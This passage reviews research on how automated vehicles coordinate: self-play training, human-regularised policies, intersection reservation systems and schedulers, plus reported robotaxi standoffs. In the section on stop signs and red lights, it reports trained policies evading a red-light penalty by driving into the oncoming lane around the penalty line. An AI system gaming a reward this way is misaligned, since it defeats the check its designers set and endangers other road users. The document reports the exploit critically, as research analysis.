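In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) trained vehicles for a zipper merge, where some vehicles in the left lane need to move right while most of those in the right lane need to move left. A vehicle could steer, change speed and use its turn signals. It gained 100 points for reaching a randomly chosen exit, and lost 500 for a collision and 250 for leaving the road.

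Training had three stages. In the first, the learning vehicle drove only among rule-based drivers, which follow a standard car-following formula and change lanes when they find a large enough gap. In the second, rule-based drivers made up 30% of the traffic, copies of the first-stage policy 30%, and copies of the current policy 40%. The third stage added copies of the second-stage policy and reduced the share of rule-based drivers to 10%.

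Tang then tested each policy 250 times in each kind of traffic. The table gives the share of trials in which the vehicle reached its exit, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Policy | Rule-based drivers only | Half rule-based, half first-stage | Second-stage traffic | Third-stage traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – | – |
| **First stage** | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – | – |
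| **Second stage** | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | 95.2% (3.2%) | – |
| **Third stage** | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 95.2% (4.4%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The success rates that Tang presents as an improvement from 63% to 98% through self-play come from different traffic. Rule-based drivers succeeded 63% of the time among themselves, while the third-stage policy succeeded 98% of the time in traffic where 40% of the vehicles were its own copies. The first learned policy had already reached 95% among rule-based drivers, and self-play made no clear difference to that rate.

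Self-play helps when the traffic changes. When half of the other vehicles were copies of itself, the first-stage policy's success rate fell to 77% and its collision rate tripled. In the same traffic, the third-stage policy succeeded 95% of the time. Tang's explanation is that a policy trained with only one kind of driver learns to exploit that driver's habits. If the others always yield, for example, it learns to be extremely aggressive.

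The learned policies were no safer than the rule-based drivers. When driving among rule-based drivers, the third-stage policy collided in 6% of trials, compared with 0.8% for the rule-based drivers themselves. When the rule-based drivers failed, it was usually because they didn't reach their exits.

In some of the runs Tang describes, a vehicle overtook to find a better gap or braked to let an aggressive driver in. In another, it signaled and waited for the vehicle beside it to pull ahead before merging. The vehicle lost a few points for signaling, so the signal may have made merging easier, but selected examples cannot establish how other vehicles responded to it.

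### Gigaflow

Tang's vehicles trained for the equivalent of about 278 hours of driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow. It simulated 9,500 years of driving, or 1.6 billion kilometres, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single policy controls every road user, including cyclists, lorries and pedestrians.

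The vehicles train with PPO on altered versions of eight synthetic maps, and each maximises its own reward rather than a team's. Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little, so the algorithm discards about 80% of the steps.

A vehicle gains 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, driving against the lane direction and accelerating harshly. The penalty for a collision is

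α + 0.1 × speed,

with speed in metres per second and α drawn at random between 0 and 3 for each vehicle. At 10 metres per second, the least cautious vehicle loses 1 point in a collision, as much as it gains at a waypoint, and the most cautious loses 4. Most of the other weights also vary at random. Some vehicles therefore drive carefully, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic.

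Each vehicle receives its own reward weights as an input but cannot observe other vehicles' weights or destinations. This lets copies of one policy take different roles, so two cars with mirror-image views of a crossing can choose different actions if one has a higher collision penalty. Neither car knows how cautious the other is, so each has to judge this from how the other moves.

The designers also made some vehicles unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally fail to detect others, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The policy learns from having to cope with these vehicles, but not from their own driving. Training consists of separate episodes of up to six minutes, and in a fifth of them all traffic lights are off. Vehicles receive a small penalty for elapsed time except while stationary, which makes them more willing to wait their turn.

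#### Behaviour at merges and intersections

In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one, and copies of the policy controlled every vehicle. After 100 million training steps, each equal to 0.3 seconds of driving by one vehicle, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, only those in the right-hand lane got through. At 5 billion, vehicles began to merge, but those from the leftmost lane still usually failed. By 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres of driving, vehicles from every lane reliably got through without incident.

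In a harder test, three streams of traffic enter a single road at an intersection without lights. Vehicles turning right were the first to learn to get through. Left turns and U-turns, which cross other vehicles' paths, took longer to learn, and all the vehicles succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps. Most of the studies in earlier sections used far less training, so their vehicles would probably not have learned these skills.

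When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 copies of the policy on a map together, all set to drive safely, the vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). The team notes that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the policy, because it drove only among equally careful copies of itself and without the random disturbances to vehicles' motion used in training.

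#### Results on outside benchmarks

Putting a policy among other kinds of drivers is a better test of coordination. The team tested a single policy on three established benchmarks without training it further.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CARLA**, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 | Rule-based, with staged hazards |
| **nuPlan** | 93.8 | 92.2 | Recorded starting positions, then a car-following formula |
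| **Waymax** | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | Recorded human paths, with speeds from a car-following formula |

Scores are out of 100, and the team devised its own combined score for Waymax. Each earlier method was designed or trained for one benchmark. But Gigaflow had an advantage on CARLA because its training maps were altered versions of CARLA's.

The policy collided in 187 of the 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. Most of the others happened because a benchmark vehicle swerved into the policy's vehicle or because the scenario began with a collision already under way.

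These are strong results, particularly for a policy never trained on human driving. But most of the vehicles it met were at least partly controlled by formulas, so the benchmarks don't test how human drivers would respond to it.

The policy also receives other road users' positions, speeds and sizes directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few or no on-board sensors could supply such a description. *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore extend self-play to policies that take simplified images of the road as input.

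### Which road rules emerge without prompting?

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes. They hope to use the resulting policy in a real vehicle there. They used similar random reward weights but a much smaller network and less training. Their main policy, a Transformer, learned from 57 years of simulated driving.

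The team built test scenarios and reviewed the vehicles' driving by hand to find out which traffic rules they had learned. No reward term specifies which lane to turn from, but in 128 scenarios that started a vehicle in the wrong lane for its turn, the vehicle failed to change lanes in time only once. It usually moved over early for right turns but waited until 1 to 3 seconds before left turns.

In 63 intersection scenarios, a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. None collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the vehicle on the main road gave way, even though the side road had a yield line. When the team hid these lines from the policy, it changed which vehicle went first in only one scenario.

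The vehicles had learned to settle who goes first, but they did not follow the legal rule. Some other difference between them, perhaps in distance or speed, must have determined the order. The copies receive about the same reward for any order that avoids a collision, so training did not particularly favor the one in the traffic code.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of scenarios. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. None of its reward terms covered how to treat pedestrians.

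#### Stop signs and red lights

On the CARLA benchmark, the Tartu policy scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The Tartu policy lost many points by breaking traffic rules.

Vehicles controlled by the policy often failed to stop at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish between stop signs and yield signs, so the team had not penalised vehicles for crossing the line without stopping. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the vehicle did not need to give way. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

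The reward had a flaw at red lights. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a vehicle loses points for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the vehicle avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. Most of the others happened because CARLA counts a violation when the light changes before a vehicle has fully entered the intersection, even if it has already crossed the line.

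### Why copies learn to rely on one another

Sisask and colleagues also concluded that their policy relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures they reviewed, it moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. On CARLA routes, it twice caused a collision by not yielding at a four-way stop. It also pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but they got stuck because neither moved out of the way.

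This reliance follows from training among copies. Suppose the copies have learned to let cars in from a side road and fail to do so only 1% of the time. With the payoffs of the two-car crossing game, going then has an expected payoff of −0.01 and yielding has one of −0.99, so a car on the side road learns to go.

If that car meets drivers who expect priority on the main road and go 10% of the time, going is now worth −9.1 and yielding −0.9. The car still goes, because that was the right choice in training. More training of the same kind may not help, because as the copies get better at braking for one another, they have fewer of the collisions from which they would learn not to depend on others braking.

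Collisions in the last part of the Tartu training show how much even a careful vehicle depends on others. Each vehicle had a collision weight between 0 and 1. About 19% of all possible pairs included a vehicle with a weight below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved such a vehicle. If one vehicle had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference.

Varied driving styles were therefore not enough to prevent the problem in Tartu. Gigaflow's inattentive drivers and sudden braking address it more directly, because they force the policy to deal with vehicles that don't cooperate. It is hard to say how much they contributed to Gigaflow's better results, since its policy also used a network ten times as large and had far more driving experience.

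### Tying self-play to human driving

Another way to reduce the problem is to keep the policy close to human driving while it trains among copies. Researchers first train a reference policy to imitate recorded drivers. They then add a penalty during self-play for differing from it. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₐ h(a) ln [ h(a) / π(a) ],

where h(a) is the probability that the reference policy takes action *a* and π(a) is the probability that the learning policy does. Suppose the reference policy brakes 90% of the time in some situation and goes 10% of the time. If the learning policy does the same, D is 0. If it brakes half the time, D is 0.37, and if it brakes only 1% of the time, D is 3.8. Small departures from human habits cost little, but abandoning them is expensive.

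Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky introduced this approach to driving in 2024, calling it human-regularised PPO. Their simulator was slow, so five days of training covered only 140 million steps in 200 traffic scenarios. *TerraZero* (2026) also criticises the method for tying vehicles to recorded behaviour, which limits how far self-play can explore beyond it.

#### SPACeR

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger reference, a large model of human traffic that takes in the whole scene, while each learning vehicle receives only its own local observations. The model scores every action by how likely a human driver is to take it, which gives each vehicle feedback at every step. *SPACeR* also swaps the two policies in the divergence, so the penalty is greatest for actions that humans would rarely take.

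The team measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated vehicles' speeds, interactions and positions on the road with recorded driving. A higher score means a closer match.

| Method | Realism | Distance from the recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play alone** | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| **Human-regularised PPO**, as re-run by the SPACeR team | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| **SPACeR** | 0.741 | 4.1 |
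| **CAT-K**, imitation only | 0.766 | 1.5 |

The distances are for the closest of several simulated attempts. Human-regularised PPO barely improved on plain self-play here. SPACeR did much better, and had fewer collisions than CAT-K, the imitation model it used as its reference. Its policy is about 50 times smaller than CAT-K and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast, which matters because the team mainly wanted realistic traffic for testing other driving software.

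SPACeR needs a separate reference model trained on a large set of human recordings, and its vehicles still score lower on realism than those of the best imitation model. However, the realism score can penalise sensible driving that differs from the recording. In one example, a vehicle lost points for continuing straight along the road because the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

#### How much human driving is enough?

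Cornelisse and colleagues found that a small amount of human driving data helps self-play considerably. They trained reference policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings, then used each one to guide 20 billion steps of self-play. Vehicles gained 1 point for reaching their destination and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no other reward terms. For comparison, they tested SMART, a model trained to imitate human drivers.

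| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play alone** | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **Self-play with reference** | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play with reference** | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play with reference** | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
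| **SMART** | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Using 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and using more made little further difference. The remaining collisions were also less severe. In a comparison of two policies, the share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) fell from 23% to 2%.

SMART's weakness was the opposite of plain self-play's. It did fairly well among recorded drivers but often collided among its own copies, perhaps because it had never been trained with vehicles that reacted to it.

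The safer policies took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scenario, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone, because they kept larger gaps and yielded more at intersections. They also left the road about twice as often. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

The 30 minutes of driving does not include the recorded maps, starting positions and destinations that the team used to set up the simulations. In the tests, the recorded drivers followed fixed paths whatever the learned vehicle did. This is a hard test of whether a policy relies on cooperation, but it provides little evidence of how people would react to the learned vehicle.

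#### Moving to another city

A policy that imitates drivers in one city may not suit another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) introduced NOMAD, a method for adapting such a policy without recordings of drivers in the new city. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, then adapted it through self-play on a map of Singapore, with traffic based on local speed limits and density. A penalty kept the policy close to its original behaviour where the new map allowed.

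This adaptation raised the share of Singapore tests in which the Boston policy reached its destination from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version the team used. Its realism score rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. A policy trained by self-play on the Singapore map without any human reference reached nearly every destination but drove less realistically. Self-play in Boston helped much less, so most of the gain came from training on the local map.

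Most of the improvement came from following the new roads rather than from coordinating with other vehicles. Off-road failures fell from 36% of tests to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

However, the change of driving side shows that self-play can replace one convention with another. In the reverse test, a vehicle using a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. After adaptation, the vehicles kept to the right and all reached their destinations.

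A map with lane directions shows which side to drive on, but not whether local drivers let others merge or how small a gap they will accept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NOMAD has trouble capturing such customs. In their main tests, the policy controlled every moving vehicle, so failing to learn a custom would not necessarily have caused a collision.

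## Does learned coordination beat reservations and traffic lights?

Vehicles trained by self-play and the other methods work out for themselves who goes first, but at an intersection a computer can assign the order. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) had vehicles reserve space in the intersection before they reached it, and many later systems build on theirs. The reservation system involves no learning, and it is much harder to beat than a traffic light.

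### How a reservation works

1. An approaching vehicle sends a request to the manager, a computer at the intersection. The request gives its arrival time and speed, the way it will turn, its size and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles. It simulates the vehicle's path and notes which tiles the vehicle would occupy at each moment.
3. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes instructions on how to accelerate while crossing.
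4. A vehicle without a confirmation slows down and asks again. It must not enter.

The manager handles requests in the order they arrive, a policy called first come, first served.

Suppose an intersection 8 metres square has one lane in each direction and four tiles, each 4 metres square. Two cars, each 4 metres long, cross at a steady 10 metres per second. Car A is heading north and asks to enter at 5.0 seconds. Car B is heading east and asks to enter at 5.2. A car travels 8 metres between its front entering a tile and its rear leaving, so it occupies each tile for 0.8 seconds. If traffic keeps to the right, the cars need these tiles at these times:

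| Tile | Car A | Car B, first request | Car B, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South-west** | – | 5.2–6.0 s | 5.7–6.5 s |
| **South-east** | 5.0–5.8 s | 5.6–6.4 s | 6.1–6.9 s |
| **North-east** | 5.4–6.2 s | – | – |

B's first request fails because both cars would be in the south-east tile between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds. B drops back slightly and requests entry at 5.7 seconds, which the manager approves. B loses half a second and enters while A is still crossing. If the manager requires a gap of 0.2 seconds between cars, the earliest B could enter is 5.6 seconds. If a single tile covered the whole intersection, B would have to wait until 6.4 seconds.

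Cars do not arrive exactly on time, so the manager reserves each tile for slightly longer than the simulation requires and adds a small margin around the car. It also has to stop cars at the back of a queue from reserving space that the front car needs. After refusing a car's request, it refuses cars farther back in that lane until that car or one closer to the intersection gets a reservation. A lost message can cause a delay but not a collision, because a car that receives no confirmation stays out of the intersection.

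### Delays against traffic lights

In Dresner and Stone's first tests, each road had one lane in each direction, and cars could not turn or accelerate inside the intersection. With about one car arriving per second, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all past their capacity. Reservations on a two-by-two grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey.

A single tile worked well only in lighter traffic. Above about 0.65 cars per second, a car that had slowed down took longer to cross, which slowed the next car even more, until traffic almost stopped. Letting cars accelerate as they crossed solved this.

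A later version had three lanes in each direction, turning cars and a 24-by-24 grid. Its average delay reached only about 0.35 seconds at traffic levels of up to about 2.5 cars per second. The conditions were favourable because the lights followed fixed cycles and every car was automated and connected. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) also notes that the large savings apply to balanced traffic in which all vehicles are autonomous.

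### Scheduling over conflict points

First come, first served can waste time. Suppose a slow lorry reaches the intersection first and needs 4 seconds to clear the other paths. Half a second later, two cars arrive from opposite sides. Their paths don't conflict, and each needs 1 second. If the lorry goes first, each car waits 3.5 seconds, for a total delay of 7 seconds. If the cars go first, only the lorry waits, for 1.5 seconds.

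A scheduler can search for the better order. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, describes systems that reserve conflict points, where two paths cross, instead of tiles. Let *e*ᵢ be the earliest time vehicle *i* could enter, *t*ᵢ the time the scheduler assigns it, and *d*ᵢ its travel time from entry to a conflict point. The scheduler minimises the total delay,

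Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ),

subject to a condition at every point that two vehicles share. If vehicle *i* goes before vehicle *j*, then

*t*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ ≥ *t*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is the time vehicle *i* needs to clear the point. If *j* goes first, the same condition applies with the vehicles swapped. Levin and Rey optimised reservation times using conflict points, as Fan, Yuan and colleagues note in *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026).

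Finding the best crossing order is hard because there are so many possibilities. Ten vehicles whose paths all conflict could cross in about 3.6 million orders, and each new arrival can change which one is best. A scheduler that minimises only the total delay could keep postponing a lorry as more cars arrive, so it needs a limit on how long any vehicle waits.

### Planning that anticipates other vehicles

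Vehicles can also work out an order without a manager by predicting what the others will do. Lin (2026), in *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, a PhD thesis from Glasgow, combines level-k reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by simulating the most promising ones more often. Each vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds:

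1. It works out a cautious "level-0" path for itself and for each nearby vehicle. These paths assume that everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction, and they include an extra safety margin of 0.6 metres.
2. It plans against the others' level-0 paths (level 1) or, if it is close to the centre, in dense traffic or facing many conflicts, against their level-1 plans (level 2).
3. It ignores vehicles whose predicted paths stay at least 5 metres from its own. With eight vehicles at the intersection, this typically leaves three or four to consider.
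4. It runs 300 rounds of tree search, looking up to 1.8 seconds ahead and discarding actions that would hit a predicted path. It then takes the best first action.

In the main test, eight vehicles started at the same distance from the centre, two on each side, and all went straight on. Lin ran 40 trials.

| Method | Trials with a collision | Vehicles that crossed in time | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
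| **Level-k with tree search** | 0% | 97.6% | 9.2 s |
| **Tree search alone** | 17.5% | 79.7% | 11.5 s |
| **Nash equilibrium planner** | 27.5% | 65.9% | 13.2 s |
| **Leader–follower planner** | 35.0% | 47.1% | 12.1 s |

The improvement is large, although with only 40 trials the true collision rate could be as high as about 7%. There were also no collisions when half of the vehicles turned left.

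Symmetric arrivals are the hard case here, as in the two-car crossing game. Lin attributes the success with eight vehicles to level-k reasoning, which lets each vehicle anticipate the others. But the levels alone cannot distinguish vehicles in mirror-image positions, which have the same distances and conflicts and therefore get the same level. Chance may also contribute. Lin explains that in an earlier test with four vehicles, random simulations in the tree search and tiny differences in position gradually broke any remaining symmetry as the vehicles replanned. The starting positions in the tests also varied at random by up to 5 centimetres.

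The same vehicles tended to yield across the 40 trials, whereas chance alone would have selected different ones each time. Something fixed in the simulation, such as the order in which it computes the vehicles' plans, may have helped determine which ones yielded, and cars with separate computers would not have that help.

Lin's baselines were all other planners, so these results don't establish how the method compares with reservations, traffic lights or learned policies.

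### Learned coordination in direct comparisons

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning to Manage Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Tomorrow's Intersections* (Guillen-Perez and Cano, 2022) describes adv.RAIM, a system that controls connected vehicles at intersections and learns through a curriculum of self-play. Compared with traffic lights, it reduced travel time by 59% and time lost to congestion by 95%. Compared with other recent intersection managers, it reduced waiting time by 56%.

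The traffic-light figures suggest severe congestion. If the 59% and 95% figures come from the same traffic and the rest of the journey took equally long, vehicles at the lights were losing about 62% of their travel time (0.59 ÷ 0.95). The 56% reduction is better evidence that learning helps, because the other managers also work without traffic lights.

Mirbakhsh and Lee (2022) combined learning with reservations. They simulated a corridor of four intersections and compared their system with fixed lights, lights that respond to traffic, and a system for connected vehicles that serves the longest queue first. Their system reduced delay compared with the longest-queue system by 50% in moderate traffic, 29% in high traffic and 23% in extreme traffic. The percentage reduction shrank as traffic grew, perhaps because a full intersection leaves less room to improve the order in which vehicles cross.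 The time saved could still have been greater in heavier traffic, where delays are longer.

*A Distributed Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cederle, Fabris and Susto, 2024) describes vehicles that coordinate without an intersection manager. Each vehicle chooses its speed from bird's-eye images of its surroundings, with separate neural networks for turning left, turning right and going straight. The vehicles had shorter travel and waiting times and higher average speeds than with traffic lights.

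The training traffic was only four vehicles at a time, one from each side, and traffic lights perform worst when traffic is this sparse. A light that is red for half of a 30-second cycle delays a car by 3.75 seconds on average even when nothing else is coming, and the car also loses time braking and speeding up again.

Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, used a large language model instead of MARL. The model assigns priority among the roads entering the intersection, without any traffic-specific training, and a conventional program converts those priorities into recommended speeds. They compared this method in SUMO with fixed lights, adaptive lights, reservations and a system that tells vehicles what speed to drive to reach a light while it is green.

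Across three levels of traffic, LIDSA reduced average delay by up to 89%. On a standard scale for grading traffic flow, it kept a C where every alternative, including reservations, fell to an F, the worst grade. When traffic was close to saturation, it reduced average waiting time by 93% and the longest queue by 61% compared with fixed lights.

The failing grade for reservations is surprising because they added well under a second of delay in Dresner and Stone's tests. The two studies used different traffic and different versions of the system, so outperforming reservations means little unless we know how well the tested version works.

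### What each approach needs

Reservations are easier to check. An engineer can verify that the manager never gives two cars the same tile at the same time, whatever traffic arrives, and every refusal has a definite reason. But the manager needs accurate information about vehicles, and the vehicles need working radios. The equipment is also expensive. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) acknowledged in *Replacing the Stop Sign* that it would be uneconomical at some intersections, and proposed a version without a manager.

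Human drivers are a bigger problem, because they cannot make reservations. Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them and let automated cars cross on red if they had a reservation. Delays fell only moderately until fewer than about 10% of cars had human drivers. The manager could then give a green light to one lane at a time, which left most of the intersection free for reservations, and delays dropped sharply.

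Learned policies can be trained under conditions that a pure reservation system cannot handle. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, connected vehicles share an intersection with human drivers and may receive messages late or not at all. Each connected vehicle at the front of its lane chooses to stop or go and announces its choice. A separate step then changes "go" to "stop" where choices conflict. The system had a completion rate of 97.5% and a collision rate of 0.1%. In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), vehicles with learned policies drove among human drivers and regulated traffic at some junctions of a simulated 14-intersection network.

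When every vehicle is connected, combining learning with reservations, as Mirbakhsh and Lee do, seems more promising than learning alone. A learned policy can search for a better crossing order than first come, first served, while the reservation grid rules out conflicting paths.

### Why most MARL studies cannot settle the question

Six of the seven intersection studies compared earlier used other learned policies as their main baselines, and the seventh used Autoware. None of those baselines was a traffic light, a reservation system or an optimised schedule. The sample is small, but it includes some of the most recent work.

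MAPS would have suited such a test well, because its central network already receives much of the information a reservation manager needs.

Outperforming another learned policy does not show that learning was worthwhile. A policy could have half as many collisions as MADDPG and still be far more dangerous than reservations, which should cause none if every vehicle follows its instructions. It is also impossible to tell whether the MAPS vehicles crossed quickly without a scheduler's crossing time for the same traffic.

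A fair test would give a well-built reservation system, an optimiser and a learned policy the same vehicle arrivals and the same information, then increase the traffic until each one failed. Repeating the test with some vehicles unconnected would test learning where it can help most.

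## Why do automated vehicles end up blocking one another?

Most streets have no reservation manager, and driverless taxis from rival companies now meet on them. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck together on a narrow street in Austin, Texas.

### The Austin standoffs

Passers-by filmed the October standoff, and Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell*, on a blog about automated driving. The Chinese trade-press article *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which the Waymo and the Zoox have met head-on in a street with parked cars along both sides and the Cybercab is caught up with them. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but moved back and forth several times without clearing the jam.

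凤凰网 attributes the standoff to the companies' separate software, which it says cannot negotiate priority with another brand's, whereas human drivers would use eye contact or a gesture. That may well be right, but a video can't confirm it, because the scene would look much the same if one vehicle had no room behind it or had stopped to wait for advice from a remote operator. Neither account includes data from the vehicles or a statement from the companies.

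The second case, in November, probably began with a driving error. Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted photos of one Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab and another right behind it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Dowling wrote that the first Waymo had turned right at the lights into the wrong lane. The photos don't show the turn. If Dowling's account is correct, no convention about who goes first would have prevented the vehicles from meeting head-on. They needed to coordinate only afterwards, when the Cybercab could not move until one of the Waymos did.

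The Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal (ABC News, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*, 2026), so a passenger can't manually back it out of a blockage.

### Jams within one company's fleet

Waymo's vehicles have also blocked one another, so clashing software cannot explain every standoff. In December 2025, three of them blocked a San Francisco street. According to Waymo, quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two of them made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. The third was coming downhill and could not get through. This was at least partly a coordination failure, since two vehicles tried to use the same space.

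Banafa, a technology expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, argues that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when vehicles are close together. This explanation fits the standoff, but Banafa was interpreting it from outside Waymo.

#### The San Francisco power cut

A much larger disruption followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems at first, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests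 rose well above normal, replies took longer, and some vehicles stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A small shortage of remote staff is enough to cause long waits. Suppose vehicles send 12 requests a minute and the staff can answer 10. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue. While they wait, the stationary vehicles hold up others, which may then need help too.

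Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per vehicle. In over 96% of them the vehicle drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to move it. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the number of vehicles stuck at dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

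*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several automated vehicles. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency.

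The jams formed mainly because hundreds of vehicles with the same software met the same unusual situation, and too many of them needed help from the same small group of people. Disagreement about who should cross first was not the main cause, but a coordination problem did develop later. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately.

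#### Blockages with other causes

Some robotaxi blockages have little to do with coordination. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymos ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday traffic and stopped in the road, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A company spokesperson quoted by EVwire blamed the congestion on heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026) describes a prank in which people were recruited to order the cars to one street, exploiting a weakness in how the company assigned trips. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light. The cause could have been anything from a software fault to a lost connection.

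### How a standoff keeps going

The simplest standoff is mutual yielding, as in the two-car crossing game. Suppose two cars both follow the rule "wait while another vehicle is within 15 metres of the crossing", and both stop 5 metres short of it. Each car then waits for the other, and neither moves. More caution makes this standoff more likely, because a car that waits for vehicles within 30 metres will wait more often.

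Giving both cars the same time limit doesn't help, because they keep starting and braking together unless there is some randomness. On a narrow street, the cars may both reverse to make room, find the road ahead clear, and drive back to where they met.

Circular blocking needs at least three vehicles and can happen even when every one of them is willing to move. Take the four-tile intersection from the reservation example, with traffic keeping to the right. Four cars, one from each side, enter together and stop in their first tile:

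| Car | Tile it occupies | Tile it needs next | Car in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northbound** | South-east | North-east | Westbound |
| **Westbound** | North-east | North-west | Southbound |
| **Southbound** | North-west | South-west | Eastbound |
| **Eastbound** | South-west | South-east | Northbound |

Automated vehicles can block one another in a circle, with each car waiting for the next to move. Waiting longer won't clear the block. One car has to back out, which is possible only if nothing has pulled up behind it. A reservation manager prevents this deadlock by keeping each car out of the intersection until it has reserved its whole path. Without a manager, a car can avoid adding to a deadlock by staying out of the intersection until it has room to leave.

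The same circle of blocked vehicles can form around a city block, with queues in place of single cars. Because of this circle, the order in which a remote worker helps the cars matters. If the worker first tells the northbound car to proceed, it still can't move because the westbound car is in front of it.

### When two good conventions clash

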